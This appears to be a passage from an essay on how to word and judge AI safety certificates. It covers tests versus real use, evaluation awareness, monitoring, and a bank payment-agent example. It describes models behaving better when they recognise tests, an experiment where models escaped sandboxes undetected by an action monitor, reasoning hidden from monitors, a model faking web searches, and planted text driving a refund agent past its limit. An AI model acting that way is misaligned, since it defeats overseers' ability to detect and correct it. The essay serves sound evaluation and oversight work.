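If a system can't distinguish tests from real use, it can't behave differently in the two. Suppose a system fails in 1% of tests and 20% of real conversations. Then running the system and guessing "real" if it fails is a way to tell them apart. This gives a guess of "real" for 20% of real conversations and 1% of tests, a difference of 19 percentage points. So if no method of guessing can achieve a difference of more than d, the failure rates in tests and in real use differ by at most d.

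Williams and colleagues try to make d small by building tests from real conversations. They cut off a conversation with an earlier model after one of the user's messages and let the new model write the next reply. As the table showed, GPT-5.2 labelled these simulations as tests about as often as it did real conversations. A model that misbehaved whenever GPT-5.2's label would be "real" would fail about once in the 10,000 traditional tests for scheming, but in about 95% of real conversations. It would also fail in about 95% of the simulations, so testers would catch it at once.

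GPT-5.2's labels still differ by 0.26 percentage points between real and simulated use, or 260 conversations in 100,000. Many misbehaviours are much rarer than that. Even if GPT-5.2 were the best possible guesser, which nobody has shown, the argument would not rule out a rare failure that happens only in real use.

Users can check the method's forecasts after a model is released. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and measured rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before did so in 7. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases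 per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2. For GPT-5.4 overall, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on outside systems, and letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the harm being tested for. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When the imitating model had aids such as a copy of the code the agent was working on, a GPT-5.4-based judge chose the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the aids, the judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

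Some differences remain however good the imitation is. The conversations come from the past, so a model with a date trigger like Hubinger's could pass all of them and fail next year. An evaluation must also be safe to run, so the evaluator can't give the system a real opportunity to do serious damage. Finally, the sample is finite, so a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

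### Reading internal activity

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it recognizes a test, including signs that don't appear in its output. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this for six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They recorded how each model's internal activity differed between paired prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and averaged the differences over 16 pairs. They then measured how far new prompts moved the activity in the direction of that average difference.

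At the best layer of each network, this measurement separated real chats from benchmark questions with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 means guessing. The models' replies hardly ever mentioned a test, and whether they did was nearly unrelated to the internal signal, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. So searching the replies and searching the internal activity can give different answers about the same prompt. The internal signal is also hard to interpret, because real chats and benchmark questions differ in style and subject, and the measurement may reflect those differences.

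A more informative experiment is to suppress the internal signs that the model recognises a test, run the same test again and compare the behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes such an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that similar changes affected safety behaviour in several open models, though differently in each.

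If misbehaviour rises when the features are suppressed, the model's good test results depended at least partly on those features. The suppression might have done other damage, so the evaluator should compare it with equally large changes to unrelated features. Heidari and colleagues found that strong interventions could degrade a model's output, and one model returned empty replies. If misbehaviour doesn't rise, the evaluator has learned less, because the suppression may have missed the features that matter.

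### Monitoring in use

Monitoring after release observes U(n) directly, as the road measurements did for the diesel cars, so it requires no assumption about whether the system can recognise tests. However, the monitor must detect failures, and it establishes U(n) only for conversations that have already happened. If the first failure causes irreversible harm, monitoring detects it too late to prevent that harm.

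Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions, written reasoning or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the study behind AISI's article, that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment in which models tried to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor read only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required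 the most complex actions. A month without alerts is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a month without failures, and a monitor's detection rate on older models may not hold for a new one.

Written reasoning may also become less useful to monitors. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The previous best was about 6 minutes.

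The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reflect the difference between what tests can support and what monitoring can support. In them, Anthropic describes pervasive unknown severe misalignment, which would probably affect tests as well, as "very unlikely". For the context-dependent kind, which might appear only in use, Anthropic instead claims that the expected harm is low and, separately, that catastrophic harm from it is likely to be mitigated. Anthropic lists among the limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

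## Wording and judging the certificate

Tests, proofs and monitoring support different claims, so a certificate has to state exactly which claim its evidence supports. It needs seven entries, and a reader who can't find one of them should ask for it before relying on the others:

1. The property: what counts as a violation in a single case, and whether the claim is Π1, Π2 or a failure rate.
2. The domain: the exact version of the system, and the inputs and period that the claim covers.
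3. The evidence: every test run, including the failures, or the proof and the checker that accepted it.
4. The step from the evidence to the claim: a bridging premise, or a statement that the certificate gives only a rate.
5. The grounds for that step.
6. What remains unproved.
7. The observations that would withdraw the certificate, and the person who acts on them.

The bridging premise and its grounds need separate entries because it is easy to write a premise that makes the universal claim follow, whether or not the premise is true. For example, if a system has passed its tests, the universal claim follows from the premise "Every untested prompt gets the same treatment as a tested one", even if that premise is false for the system.

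A claim can also remain unresolved when a system passes every test. Srivastava gives each claim one of four statuses: supported within stated bounds, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. The evaluator must set the acceptable failure rate before testing. If that rate is 10%, 25 tests without a failure leave the claim unresolved, because Srivastava's method gives an upper bound of about 14% on the failure rate.

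### A payment agent with 3,000 clean tests

Suppose a bank buys an AI agent that pays customers' bills. The supplier promises that the agent is "guaranteed never to transfer money without confirmation". It has tested the agent on 3,000 requests, randomly sampled from one month's real requests, and found no unconfirmed transfers.

"Confirmation" has to mean something that a program can check. If it meant that the customer agreed at some point in the conversation, someone would have to interpret the text, and the agent might take the words "the customer approves" on an invoice as agreement. So the bank defines a violation as a transfer for which its server holds no unused confirmation, sent from the customer's own app and naming the same payee and amount. "No transfer is ever a violation" is then a Π1 claim. (That every confirmed payment eventually arrives is a separate, Π2 claim.)

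The tests support this certificate:

> In 3,000 requests sampled at random from the March log, version 4.1 of the agent made no unconfirmed transfers. If these requests were independent and are representative of future ones, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of future requests will lead to an unconfirmed transfer. The tests included no deliberate attacks. This certificate expires on 30 September, or earlier if anyone changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

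The tests represent future requests only if the agent doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. The certificate should also give the percentage as a number of transfers, since few readers would work that out themselves. At 10,000 requests a day, a rate of 0.1% means ten unconfirmed transfers a day on average.

The bank should remove "guaranteed never to transfer money without confirmation" from the certificate. Adding "based on 3,000 tests" doesn't fix the claim, because an agent that pays out wrongly on one particular invoice could have passed the same tests. The bank should also remove "99.9% safe", because it presents an upper limit on one kind of failure as a measurement of safety in general.

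### A gate on the transfer function

The bank can justify the word "never" if it moves the confirmation check from the agent to the server. Suppose only one function on the server can move money. It does so only after finding an unused confirmation for the same payee and amount, and it marks that confirmation as used in the same step. An engineer proves from the function's code that this holds for every call. Like the earlier proof about the $500 limit, this proof doesn't depend on any assumption about the agent.

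> We have proved that no possible call to version 2.3 of the transfer function moves money without using up a confirmation that names the same payee and amount. The agent therefore never transfers money without confirmation, provided that it has no other way to move money, that only customers' apps can create confirmations, and that the server runs the code we verified.

A proof about the function can't show that the agent has no other way to move money. The agent might use a saved card number, set up a direct debit, or email a colleague in the payments team who acts on its requests. An inventory of the agent's credentials, tools and contacts will help more than further test prompts. The inventory can be wrong, as OpenAI's was when it left out what agents could do through the package registry. The 3,000 tests are some evidence, since no money left by another path in any of them, but an attacker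 would search for such a path deliberately.

Even if all the provisos hold, a customer might confirm a payment without consenting to it, because the agent could describe a payment to someone else as the electricity bill. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, observe that failures of whole systems often result from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. A certificate that covers only the transfer function leaves out the customer. The bank can reduce the danger by having the app show the payee and amount from the server's record instead of the agent's description. Any deception that remains possible should be listed under "what remains unproved".

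Srivastava works through an invented example of a refund agent with nearly the same design. In 3 of 20 tests, text planted in a document led the agent to request a refund above its limit, which refuted the claim that such text can't override the refund policy. The company then added a check on the server. The planted text still got the agent to make the requests, but none of 60 forced attempts produced a refund. Srivastava reports an upper bound of 6% on the share of such attempts that succeed. That bound is correct for test evidence, but it is weak because the check compares an amount with a limit, and someone who read the code could probably show that it rejects every refund above the limit.

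In the same example, the claim that no unauthorised refund is ever completed stays unresolved until there is evidence from real operation. The company may only run a 30-day pilot on 5% of its support tickets. A pilot with no unauthorised refunds would support the claim for those tickets and 30 days. For later refunds, the company would still need the premise that every refund goes through the check.

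### Monitoring and withdrawal

One unconfirmed transfer refutes the Π1 claim "never", even if it happens three years after the bank accepted the certificate. A certificate that uses the word "never" must therefore name someone who watches for such a transfer and has the authority to act on it. If an unconfirmed transfer occurs despite the gate, either the proof is wrong or one of the provisos is false. The bank should stop all transfers by the agent until it finds out which.

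The certificate based on tests needs a different rule, because some failures are expected at a rate of 0.1%. At exactly that rate, 10,000 live requests would produce 16 or more unconfirmed transfers just under 5% of the time, so 16 would be good evidence that the true rate is higher. But the certificate can lose its support much sooner. After one failure in the first 1,000 live requests, the combined record of 4,000 cases gives a bound of about 0.12%, which no longer supports 0.1%. Few banks would let 16 customers lose money before acting, so the certificate can require the bank to suspend the agent after a single failure. The suspension is a precaution, since one failure does not refute the 0.1% rate.

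The monitor also has to be able to detect the failure. A log kept by the transfer function can't record money that leaves by another path, so the bank should compare the confirmations with the movements in the accounts. Srivastava states the general rule that if nobody monitors a path, the absence of alarms leaves the claim about it unresolved.

Changes to the system can end a certificate without any failure. Under Srivastava's scheme for tying evidence to a configuration, a change affects only the evidence that depends on the changed part. In the refund example, a small edit to the agent's instructions affects nothing, while a major model update invalidates the evidence that the server rejects refunds above the limit. That second result is odd for a claim that is supposed to hold whatever the model does, and it comes from the dependencies that Srivastava chose for the illustration. For the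 payment agent, a new model ends the certificate based on tests but leaves the proof about the transfer function intact, because the proof never mentions the model. If the new model comes with new tools, the bank has to redo the inventory of other paths. (Srivastava's rules don't yet handle a long series of small edits that together amount to a large one.)

### What AI companies write

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a launch announcement from June, introduces Fable 5 as a model "that we've made safe for general use", which is a universal claim if read literally. The announcement adds that the model's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions, but judging safety requires knowing how often they fail to trigger when they should. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, is more careful. It attributes the general release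 to "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards", which is a claim about what the company has done.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' tests and risks, appeared in September, between these two announcements. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", meaning a way round the safeguards that would have very serious consequences. The claim that such a jailbreak exists is Σ1, and Anthropic correctly reports an unsuccessful search without denying the claim.

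The same card raises the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. A certificate should provide for this kind of revision. But since neither grade is a number, an outsider can't tell how many more incidents would raise the grade again.

Anthropic's August risk report makes eight numbered claims, most with a grade such as "unlikely" or "low". The heading of the seventh, "Threat modeling is sufficient", has no grade. The argument needs this claim as a universal bridging premise, because low risk from each listed route to harm is weak evidence about the total if the list omits an important route. The report also lists as a limitation the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

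OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. It defines the harm partly in numbers, as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI may deploy a model if the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels", but the framework attaches no probability to that phrase. The company also commits to recording why it accepts the risk, including foreseeable conditions under which this justification "may no longer hold". Those conditions correspond to the last entry on the certificate, but they are useful to outsiders only if outsiders can see them.

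The framework handles tests of dangerous capabilities well. "The model can do X" is a Σ1 claim, so OpenAI treats a model's performance in a single round of testing as a lower bound on its abilities. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has sometimes proceeded as if the model had. Under the framework, some evaluations can also help rule out a capability, but only with a bridging premise, such as that any model able to do the dangerous task could also do the easier task in the test, and would do so when asked.

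OpenAI has also begun to work towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the risk from an activity is acceptable. The format suits a learned system because an argument, unlike a table of test scores, can include a bridging premise. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, makes claims about the process at each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

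METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, that have published policies on how they will evaluate and reduce severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve such policies against 65 criteria, grouped under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. All four groups concern how a company manages risk, so a company with full marks would have a good process, but whether a particular model is safe would still depend on what that process found.

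### What laws and standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act also mostly requires a process. Levy and Perl write that developers of high-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, arrange human oversight and keep extensive technical documentation before putting the systems on the market. They cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who objects that developers largely certify themselves. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, relies on disclosure. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

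Aviation certification combines a limit on the failure rate with requirements for the development process. Levy and Perl trace the one-in-a-billion limit to the guideline ARP 4754, which sets a permitted failure probability for each aircraft function, such as flight control. Showing compliance by testing alone would take about 340,000 years of continuous operation without a failure. A separate standard for the software, DO-178, instead requires a development process in which every step is traceable.

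Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. That record depends on what counts as a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby list the Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, among disasters caused mainly by interactions between parts of a system. In such disasters, each part can meet its requirements while the requirements themselves are wrong. Software can therefore contribute to a crash without having failed by its own requirements, which is why the definition of a violation comes first on a certificate.

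Bloomfield and Rushby call a system assured if there are good reasons to believe that it won't show certain harmful behaviours, or will do so only very rarely, such as once in a million demands. For critical control systems, they say the usual requirement is less than one failure in a billion. They consider testing on its own "insufficient for anything more than everyday risks". For example, the payment agent's 3,000 tests are too few to support a one-in-a-million claim, by a factor of about 1,000. Engineers normally make up the difference by understanding almost completely how a system works, but Bloomfield and Rushby think this is infeasible for learned systems at present. They recommend trusting the learned part as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components that can stop it.

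The gate on the transfer function is a component of this kind. Payments suit the approach because a confirmation is a database record, which ordinary software can look up. A guard for a driverless car has to detect whether a pedestrian is ahead, which usually requires another learned system. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such guards require some trust in learned components, and suggest limiting that trust by using different kinds of sensors and several layers of protection.

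| Wording or requirement | Source | Kind of claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "safe for general use" | Anthropic, June 2026 announcement | Universal |
| "Threat modeling is sufficient" | Anthropic, August 2026 risk report | Universal, used as a premise |
| "low rather than very low" | Anthropic, September 2026 system card | Rate, without a number |
| "within acceptable levels" | OpenAI, governance framework | Rate, without a number |
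| Safety documentation before training continues | OpenAI, on safety cases | Process |
| Conformity assessment before sale | EU AI Act, described by Levy and Perl | Process |
| One failure in a billion working hours | ARP 4754, described by Levy and Perl | Rate |

### Does anyone claim universal safety?

None of these companies' statements promises that a model will never cause harm, so a developer could fairly object that the gap between finite tests and "never" is a problem only for a claim nobody makes.

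The objection is right about most headline claims in risk reports, but people make universal claims elsewhere, such as "safe for general use". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains another, about the company's own conduct: "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until their risks are "sufficiently minimized". This covers every such model, so one exception would make it false, but an outsider would struggle to identify one because "sufficiently" has no checkable definition. (In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules.) Chat models also produce universal claims about themselves, such as the "always refuse" rules in Mittal's audit.

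More importantly, a modest conclusion can depend on a universal premise. If a company calls the risk of an internal experiment low because the agents are in a sandbox, it relies on the claim that no agent gets out. That claim proved false at OpenAI in July 2026. The conclusion about the payment agent similarly relies on the premise "There is no other way to move money." A reader who checks only the conclusion for "never" and "always" will miss these premises, even though the conclusion is no better supported than they are.

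Acceptable risk is still the right standard for much of what AI systems do. An assistant that explains the side effects of medicines will sometimes be wrong, as doctors and leaflets are, and a developer who had to promise that it never errs could not offer it. In such cases the certificate should give an error rate, and somebody with the authority to accept that rate should do so openly.

The bank might reasonably choose a rate as well. Suppose its agent can pay at most $20 per request and the bank refunds every mistake. At 10,000 requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1% costs up to $200 a day on average, which may be less than the cost of building and verifying a gate. Because an average doesn't show how bad a single day could be, Srivastava also asks for at least one severe scenario whenever a system can act at scale. If a faulty update affected every request, the bank would lose up to $200,000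 in a day, which it could probably survive. Without the $20 limit, the same fault could empty customers' accounts before anyone read the log, so the bank would need the gate.
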